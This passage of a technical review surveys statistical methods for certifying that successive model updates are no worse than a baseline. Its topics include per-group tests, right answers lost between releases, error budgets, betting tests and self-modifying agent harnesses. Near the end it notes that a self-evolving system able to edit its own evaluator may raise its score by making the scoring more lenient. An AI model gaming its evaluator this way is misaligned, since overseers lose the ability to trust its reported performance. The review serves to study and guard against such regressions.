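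On randomly generated 10 × 10 grids, an agent had to reach a goal quickly without stepping into pits. Optimising only the weighted sum of these two objectives often made performance on one of them worse than the baseline, however much data there was. With $\epsilon$ tuned, the new method kept the rate of such failures below the permitted 10%.

The method was also tried on records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One reward was survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors had rarely used in the same situation. The table shows the estimated results when the user put all the weight on survival.

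| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |

A score of 97.7 would mean nearly all the patients survived, which is hard to believe. It probably reflects errors about treatments with little data, which the second objective discourages. The estimates come from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn against treating any of these policies as ready for use.

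### What it costs to protect groups

A developer who wants to protect 20 groups, such as users of 20 languages, could divide $\delta = 0.05$ equally and test each group at 0.0025. The probability that all 20 conclusions are correct is then at least 95%. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set a different error level for each constraint, so a developer could be stricter about groups for whom a mistake would be more serious.

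If the developer adopts one fixed candidate only when all 20 groups pass, they don't need to divide $\delta$. A harmful candidate is worse by more than the margin in at least one group, and it passes that group's test at most 5% of the time. The developer does need to divide $\delta$ to act on separate results, for example by releasing the model only in the languages that passed.

Statistical power is the larger problem. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has about a 1% chance of passing them all. The table shows how many prompts are needed when the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline in every group and the margin is 2 points.

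| Aim | Error level per group | Prompts per group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test of the overall average | – | – | 3,900 |
| 80% chance that all 20 groups pass | 0.05 | 9,700 | 193,000 |
| Separate conclusions, 80% chance for each group | 0.0025 | 8,300 | 166,000 |
| Separate conclusions, 80% chance that all pass | 0.0025 | 16,200 | 324,000 |

With a margin of 5 points per group, the total in the second row falls to about 31,000, which is far more affordable.

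Random sampling yields too few prompts from small groups. A group that makes up 0.5% of traffic would contribute about 20 prompts to a random test set of 3,900, and a random sample would need nearly 2 million prompts to include 9,700 from that group. The developer should instead sample the required number of prompts from each group separately, then weight each group's result by its share of traffic when calculating the overall average.

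The developer also has to name the groups before looking at the results. If 3,900 prompts fall into 20 equal groups and the two models are equally good in all of them, the worst-looking group will still appear about 7 points worse on average, by chance. Searching the results is a good way to find groups that may have been harmed, but confirming the harm requires new prompts.

### Right answers that an update loses

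A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, measures negative flips as a share of all items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures them as a share of the items the old model got right, which gives a higher rate. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, for instance, 365 of 3,000 answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from right to wrong. That is 12% of all the questions and 29% of those Qwen2.5 got right.

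The table shows their results for five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Update | MMLU-Pro accuracy (points) | Right answers lost | GSM8K accuracy (points) | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
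| Qwen2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

Even with a 14-point gain on MMLU-Pro, Gemma missed a quarter of the questions it had previously answered correctly. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these negative flips where the overall gain was smaller, with rates above 60% in some cases.

Some flips may be lost lucky guesses rather than lost abilities. The models answered MMLU-Pro without reasoning first, and Qwen2.5 got 41.5% right. If it guessed at random among ten options whenever it didn't know, about 16% of its right answers would be lucky guesses, and guessing again would usually get those questions wrong. This could explain up to half of the 29%. The models are also small, and each update was a new release, so a narrow fine-tuning run should lose fewer right answers. In the second round of the image-classifier experiment by Wu and colleagues,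 only 1.6% of all items went from right to wrong.

Asking each question several times separates real changes from luck. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, collected ten answers per model to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% of questions got reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse. This threshold for "reliably" is too lenient because it counts any change of two or more answers out of ten. If both models got a question right half the time, chance alone would produce a difference that large in about half of comparisons. But at least half of the changed questions moved by nine or ten answers, too large a change to be due to chance.

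The losses also differed by subject. More physics questions got worse than better between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the same was true of law questions for Qwen, although both models improved overall. A developer who had specified each subject as a group might have caught this.

### Limiting the share of prompts that get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, build a limit on the share of worsened examples into fine-tuning. They start with a set of prompts $x_i$, each with a safe answer $y_i$, and measure how much less likely that answer has become since the starting model $\pi_{\theta_0}$:

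$$\Delta\ell_i = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The chance constraint allows $\Delta\ell_i > \tau$ for at most a share $\alpha$ of the examples. The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so at most 5% of the safe answers can become more than about 10% less likely.

A count jumps from one value to the next, so gradient methods can't optimise it directly. The paper replaces it with a continuous function that is never smaller than the true share:

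$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\big(1 + \beta(\Delta\ell_i - \tau),\, 0\big) - \alpha \le 0$$

With the chosen $\beta = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$, each term simplifies to $\max(10\,\Delta\ell_i, 0)$. The constraint then limits the average deterioration to 0.005, counting improvements as zero, so gains on some examples can't offset losses on others. This is stricter than the stated 5%, and it limits the size of the losses as well as their number.

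Each training step works as follows:

1. Calculate the usual fine-tuning gradient $\nabla L$ from ten task examples.
2. Calculate $g$ and its gradient from ten safety examples.
3. If the usual step would keep to the constraint, take it unchanged.
4. Otherwise, move in the direction $-\nabla L - \lambda \nabla g$, with the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies the constraint to a first approximation.

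This roughly doubles the time per step. Entesari and Fazlyab note that the method reliably satisfies the constraint only with exact values, not with estimates from small batches.

In the experiments, three open models were first trained on 5,000 safe answers, then each was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of an ordinary task. In the main test, half of these examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. A classifier then judged the models' replies to 700 new harmful prompts. The table shows averages of three runs with GSM8K as the task.

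| Model | Harmful replies: start | Ordinary fine-tuning | With constraint | GSM8K accuracy: start | Ordinary fine-tuning | With constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept harmful replies close to their starting level but greatly reduced the smallest model's performance in mathematics. On two easier tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news stories, it limited harmful replies with little loss of accuracy. The starting level was already poor after the initial safety training, which had raised the share of harmful replies from 43% to 55% for the larger Qwen model and from 55% to 79% for Llama. A constraint relative to that level does not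 reverse the increase.

The constraint covers the likelihood of particular written answers, not the model's behaviour. Any one long answer has a tiny probability, so it can stay as likely as before while the model gives harmful answers far more often. In another of the paper's experiments, constrained fine-tuning of a safer version of Qwen-3.5-4B on the sentiment task raised the share of prompts that got harmful replies from 20% to 38%. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that likelihood doesn't capture all of the safer model's advantage, and that the limit may need to be tighter for such a model. They propose scoring the model's own replies in future work.

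The paper doesn't report what share of examples exceeded the limit, and it offers no statistical guarantee for new ones. A developer could provide one by calculating $\Delta\ell_i$ on 234 fresh safety examples. If at most 6 exceed the limit, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is below 5%. A candidate with a true share of 2% would pass this test about 80% of the time.

Certifying behaviour in this way takes many more answers, because one answer from each model is weak evidence about a single prompt. If both models answer a prompt badly 10% of the time, the baseline will answer well and the candidate badly in 9% of single-answer comparisons, even though the candidate is no worse. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% on that prompt takes about 46 answers from each model.

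### Falling back to the old model

A developer can keep the old model for the prompts an update harms instead of rejecting the update. In the opening example, sending the harmed 5% to the old model would raise the average gain from 0.9 to 1.9 points. A classifier that identified only 80% of these prompts, and wrongly diverted 10% of the others, would still give a gain of about 1.5 points.

These prompts are hard to recognise without a named group. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of items to the old model, judging risk from signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved. In their best case, on programming problems for the Gemma update, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. But 17 flips is a small sample, and they chose the signal after seeing the results. In two other cases, switching back to the old model lost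 at least as many correct answers as it repaired.

An update that can change answers in only one way is easier to control. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) tried to get a model that answers questions about images to choose "none of the above" when no option is right. Retraining with an existing method cut accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but this was the net result of losing 62 right answers and correcting 41 wrong ones. Zhang's method leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that replaces an answer with "none of the above" when a score falls below a threshold. At its strictest setting, the filter kept every right answer on 5,626 answerable questions and raised correct abstentions on unanswerable ones from 54.6% to 61.9%.

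The strictest setting also has a guarantee. The developer sets the threshold no higher than the lowest score of any right answer in $K$ groups of calibration questions, where the questions in each group share an image. A new group can lose a right answer only if that answer scores lower than every right answer in the $K$ groups. If the new group is statistically like the others, the chance is at most $1/(K+1)$, or about 0.5% with the 183 groups that Zhang used. At this setting, however, the filter can't correct any of the model's wrong answers to answerable questions.

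### When the prompts change

All of these certificates apply only to the mix of prompts in the test. In the opening example, if the affected prompts grow from 5% of traffic to more than 9.1%, the average gain becomes a loss, even though neither model has changed. More generally, if other prompts replace a share $d$ of the traffic, the average difference can fall by up to $d$ times the range of $\Delta(x)$. With scores from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of traffic could lower the average difference by up to 2 points out of 100.

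Guarantees for each group are more robust to changes in the mix of users than a guarantee on the average. If the candidate is worse than the baseline by no more than a set margin in every group, its average under any mix of those groups is worse by no more than the largest margin. This protects against a rise in the share of Welsh speakers, for example, but not against Welsh speakers starting to ask about different things.

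When the developer knows how the mix of prompts has changed, reweighting can correct the old test results. Each prompt gets a weight equal to its new frequency divided by its old one. If a language grows from 5% to 20% of traffic, each of its prompts gets a weight of 4 and every other prompt gets about 0.84. Getting the same precision as before then takes about 47% more prompts. Reweighting works only if the test set contains every kind of prompt in the new mix and a given answer still deserves the same score. It can't help with a language that was missing from the test, or with questions about tax rules that have since changed.

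The policy-control method of Prinster and colleagues can calculate its weights from the two models' probabilities. Weights for what users will ask can't be calculated this way, and the method assumes that the rest of the environment stays the same. Zorzi and colleagues make a similar assumption about other agents in a shared task, so an update to one of those agents could invalidate a certificate even if the prompts don't change.

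To detect unknown changes in the mix of prompts, a developer can train a classifier to tell recent prompts from test prompts. If it does better than chance on examples it hasn't seen, the mix has changed. But a harmful change may be hard to notice. With the shift from 5% to 9.1%, even the best possible classifier would be only about 52% accurate, and distinguishing that from chance would take about 3,900 prompts. If the developer had already identified the affected group, counting its share in about 215 recent prompts would usually be enough to detect the shift.

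When the mix changes, the developer can check whether the new model has become worse than the old one by keeping the baseline running and having both models answer a random sample of live prompts. At 200 scored pairs a day, collecting the 3,900 needed to detect a 2-point loss with 80% power would take about 20 days, and many users would get worse answers in the meantime. Testing each day's pairs separately at the 5% level would give a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, so the daily tests need a stricter level. Small groups again need their own samples, since a group with 0.5% of traffic would contribute only one pair a day.

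## Making many updates in a row

A model used for several years may go through dozens of updates, and a guarantee that holds for each update can fail for the whole series. Each test has some chance of passing a bad candidate, and these chances add up. The losses that the tests permit also add up, even if every test result is correct.

### How the chance of a mistake grows

Testing twenty candidates one after another carries much the same risk as testing them all at once. If each test uses $\delta = 0.05$, the chance that at least one candidate wrongly passes can reach 64%, even with fresh data each time.

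The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues also presents Daedalus, a repeated version of their algorithm. Daedalus collects data with the best policy accepted so far, searches for a new candidate, tests it and starts again. In the experiments, the required minimum was the same in every round. The paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one policy below the minimum over $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to $\min(1, k\delta)$ and thanked Dohyun P. Kim for finding the mistake. At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound over ten rounds is therefore 50% instead of 10%, and from twenty rounds onwards it is 100%, so the theorem no longer gives any guarantee.

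Thomas left open whether the slightly better bound $1-(1-\delta)^k$ holds, because the rounds share data. Daedalus empties its test set only after it accepts a policy, so a failed test and the next one use some of the same data. The bound would hold if every round used a new test set, since each test would then be valid regardless of earlier results.

### How permitted losses add up

If each of ten updates is allowed to make the model up to 1 point worse than its predecessor, the tenth model can be 10 points worse than the original even if all ten certificates are correct.

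Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article on migraine drugs, describes how it happens. One trial shows that drug B is not unacceptably worse than drug A, and a later trial shows the same for drug C against drug B. Neither trial includes a placebo, so a small loss of benefit at each step can go unnoticed. The article recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials that compared the older drug with a placebo.

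A developer could instead shrink the margin, but each test would then need many more prompts. Limiting the total loss over ten updates to 1 point would require a margin of 0.1 points per update. With the noise assumed in earlier examples, an equally good candidate would then need about 1.5 million test prompts for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 15,500 at a margin of 1 point.

Certificates based on win rates have a further problem, because a series of winning updates can lead back to where it started. Suppose users send three equally common types of prompt, and three models score as follows:

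| Model | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B beats A on two of the three types, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. A developer could update from A to B to C and back to A, with a 67% win rate at every step and no improvement at the end. Average scores can't form such a cycle.

### Which model to compare with

The obvious remedy for bio-creep is to keep comparing new candidates with the original model. This has its own weakness, which Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show in simulations. They wanted rules that would let manufacturers update diagnostic software without a separate review by the US Food and Drug Administration each time. (The paper appeared in the journal *Biometrics* in 2021.)

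The simulated software had two measures of accuracy, sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update was acceptable, but together they made the software worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between long declines and long recoveries. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version. The results for specificity were almost the same.

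| Each candidate must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposed update only with the latest version allowed bio-creep. The rule that compared proposals only with the original version prevented this, but once the software had improved, almost any later proposal could pass, including ones much worse than the current version. In the second simulation, this rule approved about 43 versions, while the rule requiring comparison with every approved version approved about 3.

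Testing against both the original and the latest version still allows gradual losses. If a model has gained 10 points since its first release, it can lose 1 point in each of the next eleven updates and still pass both tests. To prevent this, the developer also has to test against the best earlier version, or all earlier versions. The extra tests don't require a lower $\delta$, because a candidate has to pass every one of them. But the developer has to keep the old models running, and pairing saves fewer prompts as the models become less alike. If the differences from the latest version have a standard deviation of 0.18, as in the second round of the image-classifier experiment by Wu and colleagues, a test with a 1-point margin needs about 2,000 prompts. If the differences from a much older model have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same test needs 15,500.

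Stricter rules also delay good updates. When every proposal in the simulation was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period under the strictest rule and 77.1% when each proposal was compared only with the latest version.

China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, keeps the last registered version of a device as the baseline until a new version is registered. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), an update based on new training data needs a new submission if its performance differs significantly from that baseline. Smaller changes need no submission and don't move the baseline, so they can't add up to a large change unnoticed. However, the rule treats a change as minor if it isn't statistically significant, so a manufacturer with a small test set will detect fewer major changes.

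### An error budget for the whole series

To limit the chance of any mistake in a long series, a developer can fix one total error level and divide it among the tests. Statistical Gödel Machines work this way. Their name comes from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replaced the proof with a statistical test, and they have since revised the framework substantially. Each attempt at an update has five steps:

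1. Propose a candidate by any method.
2. Freeze the candidate and the rules of the test.
3. Reserve an error allowance $\alpha_k$ for this attempt out of the total $\delta$. The attempt uses up the allowance whether or not the candidate passes.
4. Test the candidate against the current model on fresh data at level $\alpha_k$.
5. Adopt the candidate if it passes. Otherwise, keep the current model.

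The proof that this controls the whole series is short. Let $B_k$ be the event that attempt $k$ adopts a candidate that is no better than the current model. The test is valid whatever happened before, so $\Pr(B_k \mid \text{history}) \le \alpha_k$. Adding up the attempts gives

$$\Pr(\text{any } B_k) \;\le\; \sum_k \Pr(B_k) \;=\; \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(B_k \mid \text{history})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k\Big] \;\le\; \delta$$

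The attempts don't have to be independent, and earlier results can influence both the next candidate and its allowance. The margin is zero, so every correct adoption is an improvement and losses can't accumulate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model in service never gets worse, as long as the measure of performance stays the same.

A developer who doesn't know how many updates there will be can set $\alpha_k = 0.05/[k(k+1)]$. These allowances never add up to more than 0.05, because $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, so the first $K$ allowances sum to $0.05[1 - 1/(K+1)]$. The table shows how many fresh pairs of responses each test needs for an 80% chance of certifying a 2-point gain.

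| Test | Allowance $\alpha_k$ | Pairs, Hoeffding | Pairs, normal approximation with $s = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.025 | 51,000 | 4,900 |
| Tenth | 0.00045 | 82,000 | 10,800 |
| Hundredth | 0.000005 | 113,000 | 17,300 |

The number of pairs required by Hoeffding's inequality grows slowly as the allowance shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. The first ten tests need about 710,000 pairs in total. A developer who knows in advance that there will be exactly ten tests can give each an allowance of 0.005, which requires about 64,000 pairs per test, or 640,000 in total. The normal approximation is least reliable for very small allowances, which depend on the far tail of the distribution.

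If the size of each test can't grow, progress eventually stops. Wu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a limit on how much evidence one test can provide, the expected number of adopted updates is finite even in an endless series of tests. Their bound on this number is far too large to predict when the last adoption will happen. Starting a new error budget every year avoids the problem but gives up the lifetime guarantee. With a 5% budget each year, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years could reach 40%.

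As a compromise, Feng, Emerson and Simon limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. Once a test falls outside the window, the error allowance it used becomes available again. They doubt that any fully automatic rule can control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates, and suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years.

### Tests that can stop at any time

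With an ordinary test, the developer must choose the number of prompts in advance. If the developer checks after every prompt and stops as soon as the candidate passes, even a candidate exactly as good as the current model will eventually pass. A betting test lets the developer check at any time.

Let $X_i$ be the candidate's score minus the current model's on prompt $i$, between −1 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate before each prompt:

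$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + \lambda X_i)$$

The candidate passes if the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$. If the candidate is no better than the current model, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1, even if the gambler stops on reaching $1/\alpha$. The chance of reaching $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$ (Ville's inequality), since otherwise the expected wealth would exceed 1. To allow a margin, the gambler can bet on $X_i + \zeta$ instead.

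At $\alpha = 0.05$, the target is 20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Eight wins in a row are therefore enough to reach the target, and it takes about 1.7 extra wins to offset each loss.

The size of the bets doesn't affect validity as long as the gambler sets each one before seeing its result, but it greatly affects power. For right-or-wrong comparisons with no ties, a gambler who always bets 20% tends to lose money unless the candidate's gain is more than about 10 points. For a 2-point gain and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best bet is about 8%. With that bet, by a normal approximation, the test needs about 8,500 pairs for 80% power at the first allowance and 14,700 at the tenth, far fewer than under Hoeffding's inequality. These figures assume that the developer guessed the gain and the noise correctly.

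The gambler must also start each candidate's test with a wealth of 1. In the October 2025 version of Statistical Gödel Machines, wealth carried over between candidates, so the wealth won on a good candidate could be enough for a bad one to pass. The revised version resets the wealth before each test.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues ran a numerical experiment in which a program repeatedly adjusted the setting of a method for calculating integrals. They knew the true success rate of every setting, so they could count harmful changes exactly. A rule that adopted any change that looked better on a small sample made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Statistical Gödel Machines made none and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary betting test at 5% for each candidate also made no harmful changes,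 had a very slightly higher success rate and used fewer comparisons than Statistical Gödel Machines.

In a second simulation, the strict budget led to fewer adopted improvements when improvements were small. Each run had 40 rounds, and an improvement was worth at most 10 points. Programs using a 5% allowance for each test adopted about 1.3 improvements per run, while those using a shared budget adopted only 0.3. The shared budget reduced the percentage of runs with a mistake from about 4% to 0.15%, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were adoptions of changes with no effect. Each test could use at most 512 observations, and no valid test of that size at the shared budget's tenth allowance could detect a 10-point gain more than 15% of the time.

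The image-classifier experiment on the ImageNet-100 dataset used error allowances of 2.5% and 0.83% for its two tests, but an ordinary 5% test would have made the same decisions. Two attempts in one run are too few to show how often the procedure makes mistakes. The October 2025 paper also reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark. The revised paper reports only 1.5 points in matched comparisons, because the earlier figure used a different baseline.

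Neither experiment used a language model, but *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the betting method on small Qwen2.5 models whose system prompts were repeatedly edited. The usual practice is to keep an edit if it raises the score on a small set of problems, here 40. When no real improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random, this rule kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them were useless or harmful on fresh problems. The weakest model lost 4.9 points. The betting test kept almost no edits. When one large improvement was available, it kept only that edit.

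The method controls the error for each candidate but not for the whole run. ZayxShawn found that a stricter correction across rounds sometimes missed the real improvement. This result and those of Wu and colleagues suggest that a 5% test for each candidate is adequate for a short series of updates that the developer can easily undo. A shared error budget is worth the risk of missing an improvement when there will be many updates or a single mistake would do lasting damage.

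### Using the same test set again

Collecting fresh data for every test is expensive, so developers want to reuse their benchmarks. Thomas and colleagues reused test data in their 2015 experiments, despite the risk that later candidates would adapt to it. They used a variant of Daedalus that never empties its test set, because the larger set made the bounds much tighter. Strictly, this variant's guarantee holds only until the policy first changes.

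Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, make reuse valid by telling the developer only whether each candidate passed. There are only two possible histories before the second test, pass or fail, and four before the third. However the developer reacts, ten tests can involve at most $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$ different candidates. Dividing $\delta = 0.05$ by 1,023 keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of them to at most 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, one set of about 98,000 prompts is then enough for ten tests of a 2-point gain, compared with a total of 710,000 if each test uses fresh prompts. Twenty tests need a set of about 144,000.

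Feng and colleagues improve on this simple division by passing a successful candidate's allowance on to later tests and by accounting for how similar the candidates are. In all versions, the developer can't see the scores or which questions the model got wrong. This is a serious drawback because wrong answers are often the best guide to what needs fixing.

Reuse also saves less work for open-ended answers than for medical diagnosis. A patient's diagnosis stays the same whichever model makes the prediction, so researchers can use one label many times. When a language model writes new answers, someone has to grade them even if the prompts are reused. Reuse saves the most work on questions with fixed answers, such as mathematics problems.

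Another approach is to certify improvement on a fixed set of questions. In the ImageNet-100 experiment, each test drew a fresh random sample from the same pool of 49,968 images, so each test was valid even though some images appeared in more than one. But the certificate covered only the average over that pool. A candidate that had memorised the pool would correctly pass, because it would be better on those images, even if it were no better on new ones.

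Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, use a fixed set of tasks to compare several candidates with the current model at once. Their method reads the tasks in random order, stops when the result is clear enough, and shares one error level across all rounds. It also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the new ones, so it needs fewer new scores and remains valid. They tested it on six series of updates in which Qwen 3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt. The method reached a decision in every round after reading 19.4% of the possible scores on average, and none of the decisions were wrong. The accepted prompts also raised accuracy on fresh tasks, which the method doesn't guarantee.

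None of these methods helps if the test questions have leaked into the training data, because a candidate may have adapted to them before the first test.

### Agents that modify themselves

Some systems propose their own updates, usually by rewriting the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model (its harness). The system therefore influences both the candidate updates and the data used to judge them. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes one such system, SEA. Its test for harness edits uses the error budget from Statistical Gödel Machines. The test subtracts an allowance for how an edit may change the tasks the agent meets, and accepts the edit if the lower bound on its gain is above a small negative tolerance. Because this tolerance allows small losses, they can again accumulate over many edits.

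Each statistical component has a published proof, but Sengupta states that nobody has proved the guarantee holds when the components are combined, the agent chooses the edits, and the edits change the data. The correction also requires a known limit on how strongly an edit can affect the tasks. In tests on 52 software problems, SEA solved 28 instead of 24 with one model and 34 instead of 29 with another. These results are not evidence for the certificate, because they come from single runs and the live system left out the test for harness edits, which took too long.

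Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a series of updates in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (first titled *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*). Their rule takes a candidate's measured gains on tasks where the current agent fails and subtracts the largest change the rule allows on tasks where the agent succeeds. Suppose the agent fails on 30% of tasks, a candidate's gains on those tasks add 5 points to the overall average, and its scores on the rest change by at most 4 points on average. The candidate's overall gain is then at least $5 - 0.7 \times 4 = 2.2$ points, before subtracting an allowance for measurement error.

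If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. As with Statistical Gödel Machines, the steps need not be independent. Each adopted update requires refreshed test data, because the existing data record where the old agent succeeded and failed.

The rule also has a performance ceiling. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks and gets full marks on the others scores 95 out of 100. With a permitted change of 4 points and a measurement error of 2 points, the ceiling is $100 - 0.95 \times 4 - 2 = 94.2$, so the rule can't certify further improvement. Cai and colleagues raise the ceiling with a second rule that measures the candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted one. Even then, certifying smaller gains can require more data.

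### When the evaluator or the objective changes

All these results assume that every test uses the same measure of performance. Over several years, developers replace their automatic judges, rewrite the instructions for raters and change their minds about what a good answer is. They then can't combine the certificates from each update to show that the latest model is no worse than the first.

Suppose the original model scores 60 under the first judge and its successor scores 65, so the developer correctly adopts the successor. The developer then switches to a new judge, under which the original model scores 70, the successor 62 and the next candidate 64. The developer correctly adopts this candidate too. Both certificates are right, but under the new judge the deployed model is 6 points worse than the original. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an error budget can't fix a changed evaluator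 or a badly chosen objective.

The developer can detect this by keeping the original model and the best later versions, and having the new judge score their answers alongside the current model's. This is a new comparison, so it needs its own share of the error budget. If an old version turns out to be better, the developer has to decide whether to bring it back.

A change in what users ask has a similar effect. Cai and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by subtracting the total change in the mix of tasks from the guaranteed improvement. If 1% of the mix changes at each update, the subtraction can reach 20 points over 20 updates, which is more than most series of small gains would guarantee.

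The problem is worse when the system can edit its own evaluator, because the easiest way to raise a score may be to make the scoring more lenient. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that can modify its evaluator only when the evaluator's scores disagree with those from a real-world evaluator. The paper argues that edits to the definition of a correct answer need different rules from edits to the system's guidance. A no-worse-than-baseline guarantee would require a stricter rule, under which the candidate has no influence over the evaluator that compares it with the baseline.
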